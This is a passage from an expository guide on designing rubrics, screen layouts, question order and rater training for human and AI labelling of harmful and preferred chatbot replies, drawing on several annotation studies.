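| Recommends bleach and vinegar as a strong cleaner | The reply is friendly and mentions no danger | Yes to B, level 2 |

Some disagreements remain. If a reply to a chemistry student gives the equation for the reaction, one rater may count it as "steps" and another may not. The collector has to decide whether equations count and add that decision to the rubric. Other raters may think that an assistant should never name these mixtures, even in a warning. They can apply the exception correctly and still object to it, and rewording the rubric will not settle that difference in values.

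### One overall judgment or separate criteria

Under the vague rubric, raters make one judgment, while the precise rubric breaks that judgment into parts. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby et al., 2026) calls these types holistic and analytic, terms from education. A holistic judgment is quicker, but each rater decides privately how much each consideration counts.

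Hosking and colleagues tried to recover those private weights with a regression that estimated how much each of the ten faults marked by their crowdworkers lowered a reply's overall score. Factual errors, and errors in restating information from the user's request, lowered it far less than refusals did. A collector who cares about accuracy therefore can't rely on an overall score to reflect it.

Asking about accuracy directly is better, but raters don't answer each question fully independently. The experiment included some replies that the same model had written for a different prompt. These replies were off topic, which doesn't make their statements false or contradictory, but raters reported more factual errors and more contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression that influences every later answer. Agreement also varied by question. On Gwet's AC1,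 another chance-corrected measure, it was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check.

Separate criteria also need a rule for combining them. When Huynh and colleagues compared student essays, they counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule avoids weighing organization against vocabulary, but it leaves many pairs without a winner. They report that such cautious rules tended to lower agreement between AI raters and people.

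A judge without a clear rule will make one up. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of replies with expert-written criteria and had language models judge them. One task required a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. One reply was a screenplay with an invented player, and the other wasn't a screenplay. The AI judge noted that both failed the quarterback requirement, then chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. In another pair, both replies met every criterion, so the judge added a new one to pick a winner. Human raters could easily do the same. A rubric for comparisons should specify which criteria are compulsory and what to do when both replies meet them or neither does.

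### Separating harmlessness from helpfulness

Suppose raters give each reply one score from 1 to 5 for being "helpful and harmless". A refusal might get a 3 because it is safe but useless. A rater who gives credit for thoroughness might also give a 3 to detailed instructions for making toxic gas. The two replies would then look the same to anyone who sees only the scores.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in DiagSafe, a safety test with a separate rubric for each of its 3,489 prompts. One part of each rubric lists the harms that a reply to that prompt could do. The other part has the same eight yes/no questions about usefulness for every prompt, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 3. A bare refusal scores 1, and a direct, factually consistent answer scores 3.

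An AI judge applied these rubrics to 11 models. GPT-OSS-120B rarely gave unsafe replies, but most of its usefulness scores across the 11 areas of harm were below 1.5, partly because it often just refused. Llama-3.1-8B was about as unhelpful, with an average of 1.43, but its unsafe rate averaged 41%. A developer would need to fix different problems in these two models, which a single combined score could easily hide.

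The same applies to preference labels. DeepMind's researchers collected preference labels and rule-violation labels for Sparrow separately, which let them see the trade-off between pleasing raters and following the rules.

### The prompt, the reply or the whole conversation

BeaverTails, a dataset from 2023, is an early example of labeling a prompt and its reply together for harm. Berlin and Swanda (2026) point out in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that it assigns a single set of harm labels to each pair. These labels can't record separately what the user wanted and what the model did.

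Berlin and Swanda of Cisco use two yes/no labels instead. "Intent" records an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and "content" records whether harmful material appears in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the labels are yes for intent and no for content. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, the labels are no for intent and yes for content.

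Developers can then act on whichever label they need. A public chatbot may only have to block harmful content, while a company's security team may want a record of every harmful attempt, including failed ones. Both labels apply to the full conversation, because a user can build up to a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages.

Raters may also find replies harder to judge than prompts. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of prompts and replies in 13 language settings, built from regional AI regulations. To check the labels, ten raters judged each item. They saw one item at a time with one written rule and said whether the item broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, 88.1% for the simplest prompts and 72.6% for replies.

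These figures measure how often people matched labels from a panel of language models, not how often they agreed with one another. The researchers also wrote the replies to be borderline between safe and unsafe, so the gap may reflect how hard those replies were to label more than any general difference between prompts and replies.

Taking the majority vote of the ten raters raised agreement with the reply labels to 82.7%. If every rater had an independent 72.6% chance of matching the label on every reply, the majority would match about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that on some replies the raters split evenly or most of them disagreed with the label. For those replies, the collector should check the label and the rule before blaming the raters.

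### Levels and categories

A yes/no label records whether a reply is harmful but not how harmful it is. *Paved with True Intents* used a four-point scale with two "uncertain" grades, which let raters express doubt. After the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. They had chosen difficult prompts, which an earlier set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary prompts.

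Most disagreements on the full scale were between neighboring grades. Reducing the scale to safe and harmful removes some of these disagreements and magnifies others. Two raters who chose "completely safe" and "uncertain safe" now agree, while two who chose "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" now disagree completely, although they were also only one step apart. Collectors who keep the original grades can tell these small disagreements from large ones.

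The two middle grades record how sure the rater is, not how bad the harm would be. A rater who is certain that a prompt is mildly harmful has to choose "completely harmful", and one who half suspects a plan for mass murder has to choose "uncertain". The first rubric in this section has neither kind of scale, and the second has severity levels that describe consequences. A developer who will treat severe harm differently from mild harm needs levels like these. If the labels will only be used to block or allow replies, a yes/no label with an "unsure" option for difficult cases may be enough.

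Many rubrics also require raters to identify the kind of harm involved. Berlin and Swanda studied three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each, they wrote a "constitution", a long document with required elements, decision steps, rulings on difficult cases and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. Three language models from different companies and four people used these documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a publicly available safety test.

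The researchers then examined all 91 cases in which the majority of three people and the majority of the models disagreed about intent. They found two systematic errors by the human raters:

- Raters treated the categories as mutually exclusive. They filed a conversation under financial harm, for example, and answered no for non-violent crime without checking it against that definition.
- Raters reacted to alarming wording without working through the decision steps. They flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, and political criticism of public figures.

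"Error" here means a departure from the document, which the researchers wrote themselves. A reasonable person could still think that a death threat without a clear target is harmful.

Collectors can easily fix the first error by asking a separate yes/no question about each category and telling raters that several can apply. This takes longer, and broad categories will still produce inconsistent labels. When the researchers had one model apply different published definitions to the same conversations, the definitions of non-violent crime led to different labels for between 209 and 587 conversations per 1,000. Published taxonomies differ on whether that category includes hacking or copyright violations. Collectors can avoid much of this inconsistency by listing what belongs in each category.

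### Exceptions and examples

The second error is harder to fix because the exceptions were already in the document. Raters have to notice an exception when they need it. DiagSafe lists the exceptions for each possible harm, such as a neutral explanation of a concept or a clear refusal, right next to that harm. The precise cleaning-products rubric does the same on a small scale. The word "only" also matters in that rubric, because without it raters could answer "no" for a response that opens its instructions with a warning.

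Examples are most useful in pairs that differ in one important respect. The BabelSafe raters saw a rule against providing instructions for illegal activities, with two sample questions. One was how to break into a house without getting caught, and the other was what the legal consequences of breaking in are. Both are about break-ins, so the pair shows that the label depends on the purpose of the request. The rule is less clear, because it forbids providing instructions and neither question provides any. A literal rater could decide that neither question breaks it. Rules for prompts should refer to what the user asks for, and rules for replies should refer to what the model gives.

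*RubricBench* followed several rules that would also suit human raters. Each rubric has between two and ten criteria, and each criterion is a yes/no question about exactly one requirement. Experts wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, so that they couldn't tailor them to a reply they liked. They included requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two experts drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and removed anything subjective or unnecessary.

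More detailed criteria don't always improve ratings. Huynh and colleagues gave AI raters edited rubrics and compared their scores with existing human scores. Examples and added context generally raised agreement, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. The effect also depended on the model. When AI raters judged the organization of one set of essays, adding context and three examples raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.547 to 0.529. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of human raters by Wu and Quinn, in which concrete examples improved accuracy specifically among raters who lacked relevant knowledge.

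### How much written criteria help

The clearest gain in agreement among human raters comes from *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Two experts compared pairs of websites that language models had built for the same request. On 100 pairs without a rubric, they agreed 65.0% of the time. The researchers then wrote a "rubric tree" for each of 50 pairs, with three main branches: what the user intended, how the page looks and how it behaves in use. Each branch divides into smaller points and finally into pass-or-fail tests, whose results are combined back up the tree. With these trees, agreement rose to 92.0%.

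Most of the gain came from ties. When the researchers left ties out, agreement was 91.3% without the rubric and 95.5% with it. In both conditions, the experts rarely chose opposite winners and mainly disagreed about whether a difference was large enough to count. The tests gave them a common way to decide. Chance could explain the 4-point rise without ties, but not the rise from 65.0% to 92.0%, even with samples this small. The two conditions also used different numbers of pairs, so differences between the items may have contributed.

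*RubricBench* measured how often language-model judges chose the same reply as the human label in the dataset. With no rubric, seven of them did so between 38.8% and 57.3% of the time. With rubrics they wrote themselves, the range was 46.7% to 60.4%, and with the expert-written rubrics it was 73.4% to 85.3%. The researchers deliberately selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident, so rubrics would probably make less difference on ordinary pairs.

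The gap was largest for safety. Judges using rubrics they had written themselves mostly got between 25% and 39% of these pairs right, which is worse than chance, while judges using expert-written rubrics got between 88.8% and 95.0% right. The models' rubrics often lacked a criterion for when the assistant should refuse, so the judges favored the reply that did more of what the user asked.

In *WebDevJudge*, by contrast, rubrics written by a language model worked almost as well as human ones, with 90.0% agreement. That model had human-written examples to imitate, and its task was easier to specify than safety. The studies also measured different things, and the 90.0% figure doesn't show that the generated criteria were right, because raters who share a poor rubric may still agree that often.

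DiagSafe also used a language model to write its rubrics, based on detailed category definitions that safety experts had reviewed. An AI judge agreed with human labels on 95.34% of 236 replies when given the prompt-specific rubrics and 87.29% when given a generic safety instruction, a difference of 19 replies. With only the detailed definition of the harm category, it agreed on 86.86%. This suggests that a long definition helps less than a few criteria written for the specific item. The same model wrote the rubrics and judged the replies, which may have inflated the gain, but two other models also improved, by about 5 and 9 percentage points.

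Berlin and Swanda's results for long definitions are more favorable, at least for language models. For non-violent crime, the three human raters disagreed about intent in 301.0 of every 1,000 HarmBench conversations, and the three models disagreed in 84.2. For harassment, the rates were 43.4 and 37.9, a difference of only two or three conversations in the sample. The researchers argue that people can't hold such long documents in mind and fall back on intuition. This is plausible, but the human raters never worked from a short definition, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the detail helped or hurt them.

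The models labeled conversations using both the one-paragraph definitions and the full documents. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 per 1,000 using the one-paragraph definitions. With the full documents, disagreement fell below 3 per 1,000 for the leading models. The documents exclude a lot of material that the short definitions caught, such as violent fiction and insults aimed at the AI. Part of the drop may therefore come from models flagging fewer conversations, which gives them fewer chances to disagree.

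### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

A clearer rubric can make labels worse. Suppose 100 replies concern cleaning products, and 30 of them name a toxic mixture. Experts consider 10 of those 30 harmful because they give instructions, and the other 20 safe because they are warnings. Two raters using the vague rubric both mark the 10 sets of instructions harmful and the 70 replies that name no toxic mixture safe, but each of them guesses on the 20 warnings.

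The raters will agree with each other on about 90 replies, and each will match the experts on about 90. If the collector adds a clear rule that any reply naming a toxic mixture is harmful, the raters will agree on all 100, and kappa will rise from about 0.69 to 1. But each will match the experts on only 80, because they will mark all 20 warnings harmful. If the rule had an exception for warnings, the raters would agree with each other and with the experts on all 100.

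Real rubrics also contain rules that are clear but wrong. In one *RubricBench* example, a user asks what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert-written rubric rewards a reply that asks for the rate. A model-written rubric instead rewards correct arithmetic. Any two raters could check the arithmetic and get the same result, but the rule led the judge to prefer a reply that had assumed a 3% rate.

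Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the disputed parts of a rubric brings language-model judges' scores closer to people's. Five models scored items from three public datasets with human labels. The researchers split each rubric into small criteria and identified the ones on which the models disagreed most. An editing model then rewrote those criteria without seeing the human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest.

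On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the models by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting random criteria had almost no effect. Yet the models' correlation with expert ratings changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and casual chats, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the researchers' preset standard. Human raters might respond differently, but the risk is similar. A collector who edits a rubric until disagreement disappears could lead raters to agree on a wrong interpretation.

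Clear wording also can't supply knowledge that raters lack. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a confident tone misled raters even though they had a fairly clear question, whether a reply was "factually incorrect". Confidence also correlated with overall scores at 0.68, though this may be because better replies sound more confident. A rubric can require raters to look up each claim, but then they need time to do it.

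Adding criteria may even change the answers to questions that stay the same. Hosking and colleagues confirmed that their raters were subject to priming, meaning that what people have just thought about affects their next judgment. Filling in a list of errors may therefore shift raters' overall scores, so a collector can't safely compare scores from before and after introducing such a list. Using separate groups for the two tasks, as Hosking and colleagues did in their main experiment, avoids the problem.

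A collector can test for all this before the main round of labeling. The collector first sets aside perhaps 200 items and has them labeled by people who know the subject, have time to check the facts and haven't seen the rubric. Separate groups of raters then label the same items, one group using the old rubric and the other using the new one, so that nobody remembers earlier answers. For each version, the collector calculates how often the raters agree with each other and how often they match the outside labels. With 200 items and a match rate of about 85%, the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way, so small improvements won't show up.

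Looking at the labels that changed is more sensitive. If the new rubric changes the majority label on 30 items, with 15 moving toward the outside label and 15 away from it, the rubric has changed how raters label without making them more accurate. Han and Kim's control is also worth copying. It is a version of the rubric with equally long edits to undisputed criteria, and it shows whether the choice of what to clarify made any difference.

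Finally, the collector can include pairs of replies that make the same claims, one confidently and one cautiously, along with a few replies to the wrong prompt. If raters mark more factual errors in the cautious replies or in those to the wrong prompt, they are judging something other than accuracy, even if they agree with each other.

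## Arranging the screen and the order of questions

Two collectors using identically worded rubrics can still get different labels because one asks both questions on a single screen and the other splits them across two. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect on harm labels in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

### Five screens, one set of definitions

The researchers took 3,000 English tweets from an older collection, deliberately including some on which earlier raters had disagreed. They recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of five screen designs. All raters read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples of each. A tweet could count as both. Each rater labeled up to 50 tweets, and three raters labeled each tweet in each design.

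| Design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two passes: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two passes: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

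With the same tweets and definitions, a company using the two-pass design that starts with hate speech would report a quarter more hate speech than one using the single screen. With about 180 raters per design, chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but it could explain the small ones. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between the two designs with two screens per tweet as highly significant. That result is hard to reproduce because, with about 9,000 labels per design, the difference is only roughly two standard errors, even before accounting for each rater supplying up to 50 of those labels.

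The designs also produced different labels for some individual tweets. When the researchers compared the majority labels from each pair of designs, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this difference is ordinary disagreement between raters, but we can't tell how much because the experiment had no second group of raters using the same design.

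Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design, using BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. They averaged the results of ten training runs and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on tweets with and without the label, so guessing scores 0.5. Tested on labels from all five designs, the classifiers differed modestly, scoring between 0.772 and 0.802 for offensive language, with the single-screen design lowest, and between 0.681 and 0.704 for hate speech. Their predictions also agreed with each other more than the labels had, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech, so training seems to have averaged out some of the noise in the labels.

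The choice of test labels also affected scores. Classifiers for offensive language scored below average on labels from the single screen, while classifiers for hate speech scored highest on them. Developers usually test a classifier on held-out labels from the same collection, so its score depends partly on the screen layout, and they can't tell this from the score alone.

### Why the order of questions matters

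Survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, which researchers call satisficing. The hate speech button came first on the single screen, so a rater who saw a tweet that was both hateful and offensive could select that button and move on. That would explain why this design produced the fewest offensive-language labels, but not why it also produced the fewest hate speech labels. Kern and colleagues also suggest that seeing the two labels together may make people dwell on the difference between them and treat them as competing options. Their data can't separate the two explanations, and they write that they should have included a sixth design with the buttons in reverse order.

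When the questions come one after the other, raters may read the second in light of the first. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), found a larger effect of order. It used only 20 tweets but 1,007 raters, according to the slides of a talk on the project, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022). These are the results as Kern and colleagues report them:

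| Design | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Hate speech labels fell by 7.3 points when the hate speech question came second, but offensive-language labels didn't rise when their question came first, and were even slightly lower. The effect was therefore less symmetrical than Kern and colleagues suggest when they say that reversing the order had the converse effect. It may be that raters who can't yet call a tweet offensive use "hate speech" for anything vile, while raters who have already marked it as offensive look for something more before adding the graver label. In the 2023 experiment, raters also applied the hate speech label more often when that question came first, but the differences were only 1.4 and 1.7 points.

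Fatigue may affect labels in the two-pass designs. Annotators applied the offensive language label 54.4% of the time when it came in the second pass and 59.0% when it came in the first. For hate speech, the rates were 31.8% in the second pass and 33.5% in the first. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but didn't test for it, and the first question could have influenced answers to the second here too.

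None of these raters judged AI replies, but anyone who asks both which reply is better and whether each is acceptable faces the same problem. In the household cleaning example, a rater who has just chosen the reply that names the dangerous mixtures may be reluctant to mark it harmful. A rater who is asked about harm first may hesitate, mark that reply harmful, and then feel bound to prefer the refusal. The experiments on tweets make such effects plausible but don't show how large they would be.

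Kern and colleagues found no design clearly better than the rest and suggest using several. With two questions, the simplest way to do this is to randomly assign half the raters to each order and store the order with every label. This makes individual labels a little noisier, but it lets the collector check whether the share of replies rated unacceptable depends on the order, which is impossible when everyone answers in the same order.

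### First reply or second reply

The position of a reply can affect ratings as much as the order of the questions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Most of this difference came from slight preferences. Raters found the second reply "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

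NVIDIA's researchers suggest that raters may favor whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second replies. The separate helpfulness scores had a similar gap, with the second reply scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This seems to support the stronger-model explanation, but the same raters gave those scores with both replies in front of them, so a bias toward the second reply could have affected the scores too.

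Swapping the replies in half the tasks would separate the explanations. Call the reply that originally stood second Y. Leaving out ties, Y won 53.3% of the time (41.6 out of 78.1). Suppose raters now see Y second in half the tasks and first in the other half:

| Cause of the gap | Y wins when shown second | Y wins when shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models wrote Y | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Raters favor the second reply | 53.3% | 46.7% |
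| Both, equally | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The average of the two win rates, minus 50, gives the advantage of Y itself, and half the difference between them gives the position effect. In the last row, both are about 1.7 points. The test needs a fair number of pairs. With the 7,118 pairs in NVIDIA's final dataset, half in each order, a gap between 53.3% and 46.7% would be more than five standard errors wide. With 500 pairs, the same gap would be about one and a half standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

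There is some experimental evidence that people favor the last reply they are given. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) presented replies one after the other, as text or as speech. Raters scored the second reply about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the effect didn't differ detectably between text and speech. Differences in quality can't explain the effect, because each reply appeared in both positions. The effect may not be as strong when both replies are on the screen together, because raters can look back and forth.

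Swapping the order of replies makes the comparison between two models fair, but it doesn't correct individual labels. If a rater chose a reply only because it came last, that label is still wrong, though about as many errors will favor the other model. A collector who needs each label to be right can show the same pair to different raters in both orders. If whichever reply is shown second wins both times, the pair is probably close to a tie.

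The same limit applies to a method NVIDIA used when training models that read both replies and write a comparison. NVIDIA added a copy of each training example with the order of the replies, and the label, switched. This prevents a model from learning that the second reply usually wins, but a reply that won because of its position is still labeled the winner in the copy. Reward models that score one reply at a time can't learn the position bias directly either. But if one model's replies always come second, the reward model may learn to favor that model's style.

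### Highlighting tools and other changes to the interface

An interface that raters like does not necessarily improve their labels. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) asked six trained raters at Google what bothered them about their screen. The raters had spent at least six months picking the best of five summaries of an article. The researchers then built a new screen with more readable text and a highlighter. Clicking a word in the article or a summary highlighted it wherever else it appeared. This was meant to make overlaps easy to spot.

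Average kappa fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. The highlighter may not have caused the drop, because the task changed at the same time. Raters now had to rank as many of the best summaries as they wanted, which is harder than choosing one. They were also new to the tool, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The study can't separate the effects of these changes. A collector can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time and giving raters practice before comparing agreement.

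The raters' opinions were a poor guide, and records of what they did were more informative. All six said the highlighter was useful, yet one never highlighted a word and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people who depend on the work may feel they have to praise a new tool. Agreement was related to how often raters changed their first choice before submitting, so those changes could help identify pairs that need more raters.

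### Telling raters who is asking

Raters often have to judge a reply without knowing who it is for. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether coffee is good for them. A reply praising its antioxidants may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions and answers for such prompts, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", and showed these to raters alongside the two replies being compared.

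Three people judged the replies to each of 100 prompts for three pairs of models. The researchers compared three arrangements, in which the extra information went to nobody, to the raters only, or to both the raters and the models that wrote the replies. They measured agreement as the average share of raters who chose the majority answer, without correcting for chance. Agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points when only the raters had the information, and by 3.0 to 8.7 points when the models had it too. Only the largest of these six gains was statistically significant. Agreement among AI raters rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and all of these gains were significant.

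The information may not account for all of the increase in agreement. Raters who saw it had to check whether each reply met each of the user's stated needs before choosing a winner. They were in effect using a rubric written for that prompt, and such rubrics raise agreement on their own.

The paper also reports that context can reverse which model wins. Among human raters, this happened only when the models had the context too and so gave different replies. GPT-4o, for instance, lost to Gemini-1.5-Flash by 40% to 49% without context but won by 53% to 33% when both the models and the raters had it. When only the raters had it, human raters still preferred the same model in all three pairs, while AI raters reversed their preference in all three, though one pair had been nearly even. Malaviya and colleagues also found that raters with context gave fewer reasons about style, tone and length.

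The drawback is that a collector who invents the user also decides what counts as a good reply. In a separate check, people judged only about 76% of the invented questions important. Labels collected this way show which reply serves the imagined user. To learn what serves the public, a collector would have to vary that user to resemble the real audience. Harm labels need even more care, because raters who read that the person asking about bleach and ammonia is a school caretaker will probably pass replies that they would have marked harmful for an anonymous user. The collector should give raters only the information the deployed model would have.

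### Reading or listening

Developers of voice assistants often take preference data from people who read the replies, then convert those replies to speech. Broukhim and colleagues tested whether the preferences still hold when the replies are spoken. They took 100 prompts, each with two replies, from an existing dataset and used a speech program to read the replies aloud. One group of raters read the replies and another listened to them, with about nine ratings per reply in each group. Both groups gave the same reply the higher average score for 53 of the 100 prompts, when chance alone would produce about 50.

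Noise accounts for some of this, since even an average of nine ratings isn't perfectly stable. The averages had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, and the gaps between two replies' scores were as reliable as the scores themselves, the groups should have picked the same winner about 78% of the time. The gaps may well be less reliable, which would lower that figure, because raters' agreement about which prompts got good replies at all adds to the reliability of the scores but not of the gaps. As with Kern's five screens, there was no second group of readers to measure the noise directly. The 53% is striking, but it does not prove that listeners want different things.

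Other results suggest that the medium does change people's judgment. Longer replies got higher scores in both groups, but the effect was about 40% stronger for readers, who can see the length at a glance. Listeners named a winner with a smaller gap between their two scores, 28 points on average compared with 42 for readers. Anyone who uses a fixed threshold to turn scores into preferences would therefore need a different threshold for speech. The winner also changed more often for prompts that made sense only after the previous message (68%) than for other prompts (35%).

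The voice also seems to matter. With a more expressive voice, the difference in how readily people picked a winner shrank by about three fifths, though that voice also differed in speed and came from different software. The researchers removed anything that might upset participants, so these findings cover only inoffensive conversations. Until someone tests harmful replies, it is safer to have raters judge replies in the medium in which users will receive them.

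### Answers suggested by an AI

Data collectors can save time by having an AI fill in each label and asking raters only to correct mistakes. Raters may then accept the AI's label without really checking it, and the form's design can make that more or less tempting.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers and a task that had right answers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, with statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. They varied three things at random:

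- Workers who called a figure wrong either had to enter the right one or could simply move on.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth.

The results come from the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong. Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the two groups no longer differed after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The abstract, though, presents the drop in rejections as a loss of engagement. Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a clear effect. Workers with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions than skeptical workers did.

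Workers' accuracy was 68%, only 11 percentage points higher than if they had rejected every suggestion. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Checking suggestions may therefore work well for slips but badly for questions of definition, which make up many of the hard cases in harm labeling. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made workers more or less accurate.

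Many forms for harm labels let raters confirm "safe" with one click but ask for a category, a severity level and an explanation if they choose "harmful". If raters respond to this extra work as Beck's workers did, they will miss more harmful replies and wrongly flag fewer safe ones. Overall accuracy might not change, but a developer of a safety filter may care far more about the missed replies. The form could ask for an equally long explanation of "safe" labels. Beck and colleagues instead suggest dividing the work, so that one group decides whether a suggestion is right and another supplies the corrections.

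Suggestions can also bias all raters in the same direction, and measuring their agreement won't reveal this. A collector can check for it by hiding the suggestion from a random subset of raters and comparing their labels with those of the other raters.

### AI raters are sensitive to the design too

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested whether task design also affects labels from language models, which don't get bored or look for the shortest way through a form. Seven models from three families, including GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4, labeled the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions. The study combined three choices into 12 task designs. The model labeled offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first. It saw either one tweet or six at a time, and it gave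 labels either alone or with a confidence score. Each model labeled every tweet three times in each design.

Checking an AI rater only by running it again would make it seem far more dependable than it is. The labels hardly changed when the researchers repeated the same design with the same model (median kappa 0.91), but the median kappa fell to 0.76 when they kept the model and changed the design. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

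To compare the models with people, the researchers used the labels from Kern's five screens and the six AI designs that didn't ask for confidence. The share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the human designs and 4.6 across the AI ones. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1. The AI raters were 1.4 times as variable for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech, although the comparison is loose because people and models didn't get the same set of designs.

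The same change could also push people's and models' labels in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' by 2.7. Sending tweets in batches of six is an obvious thing to try because it cut costs by about 76%, but its effect varied by model. It lowered offensive-language labels by 20 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent of the seven models, and by 0.1 for GPT-5.4. Neither a pilot with people nor a test of another model can therefore show how a given model will react to a design.

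The models' confidence scores matched how often a model agreed with itself much better than how often it agreed with people. Just asking for the scores raised offensive-language labels by 2.3 points.

AI raters can also have position effects, although this evidence needs to be read as carefully as NVIDIA's. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude had position biases of 25% to 75%, far larger than the 5.1 points among its own human raters. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two models judge 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini favored reply A on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%). GPT-4.1-mini favored it on 17 (59%), which could be chance. Yagubyan treats reply A as the one shown first and calls this a position bias.

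According to the paper, the order changed at random between trials, which doesn't fit that reading. On at least half the questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in 96% or more of its trials. If A only meant "shown first", a judge that consistently preferred one reply would have chosen A in about half the trials and B in the rest. More likely, A stood for a particular model's reply or the order stayed fixed. In either case, the result could reflect the quality or style of the replies. Recording the position and source of each reply separately would have settled the matter.

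Reiter and colleagues recommend that anyone using AI raters compare at least two reasonable designs on the same items. Two designs are enough to reveal a problem but not to measure its full size, so a study that depends on the exact share of harmful replies should use more designs and report the range of results. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one can use the same design for both and compare the results. This works if the design affects the ratings of both models equally, which may not be true when one model writes curt refusals and the other writes long, careful warnings.

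## Selecting and training raters

Once the rubric and the screen are ready, the collector has to decide who will use them and how much to teach those people first. Most of the programs that developers have described in public follow some version of this sequence:

1. Screening test. Candidates label sample items, and the collector hires those who score high enough.
2. Instructions. New raters read the rubric and ask questions about it.
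3. Practice with feedback. Raters label items that the collector has already labeled, and learn after each one which answer the collector chose and why.
4. Calibration round. All raters label the same items independently, then discuss the ones they disagreed on.
5. Live work. Raters label new items, usually alone.
6. Periodic recalibration. Raters return to shared items every so often, because standards drift and rubrics change.

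Under the rubric for replies about household cleaning products, a rater who marks a warning about bleach and ammonia as harmful during practice would immediately learn about the exception for warnings. A calibration round is better at finding gaps in the rubric, such as the open question of whether a chemical equation counts as "steps". If six of ten raters say it does and four say it doesn't, correcting individual raters won't help. Checking whether the round worked requires new items, because raters who have just agreed on an answer will repeat it.

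### What a screening test can catch

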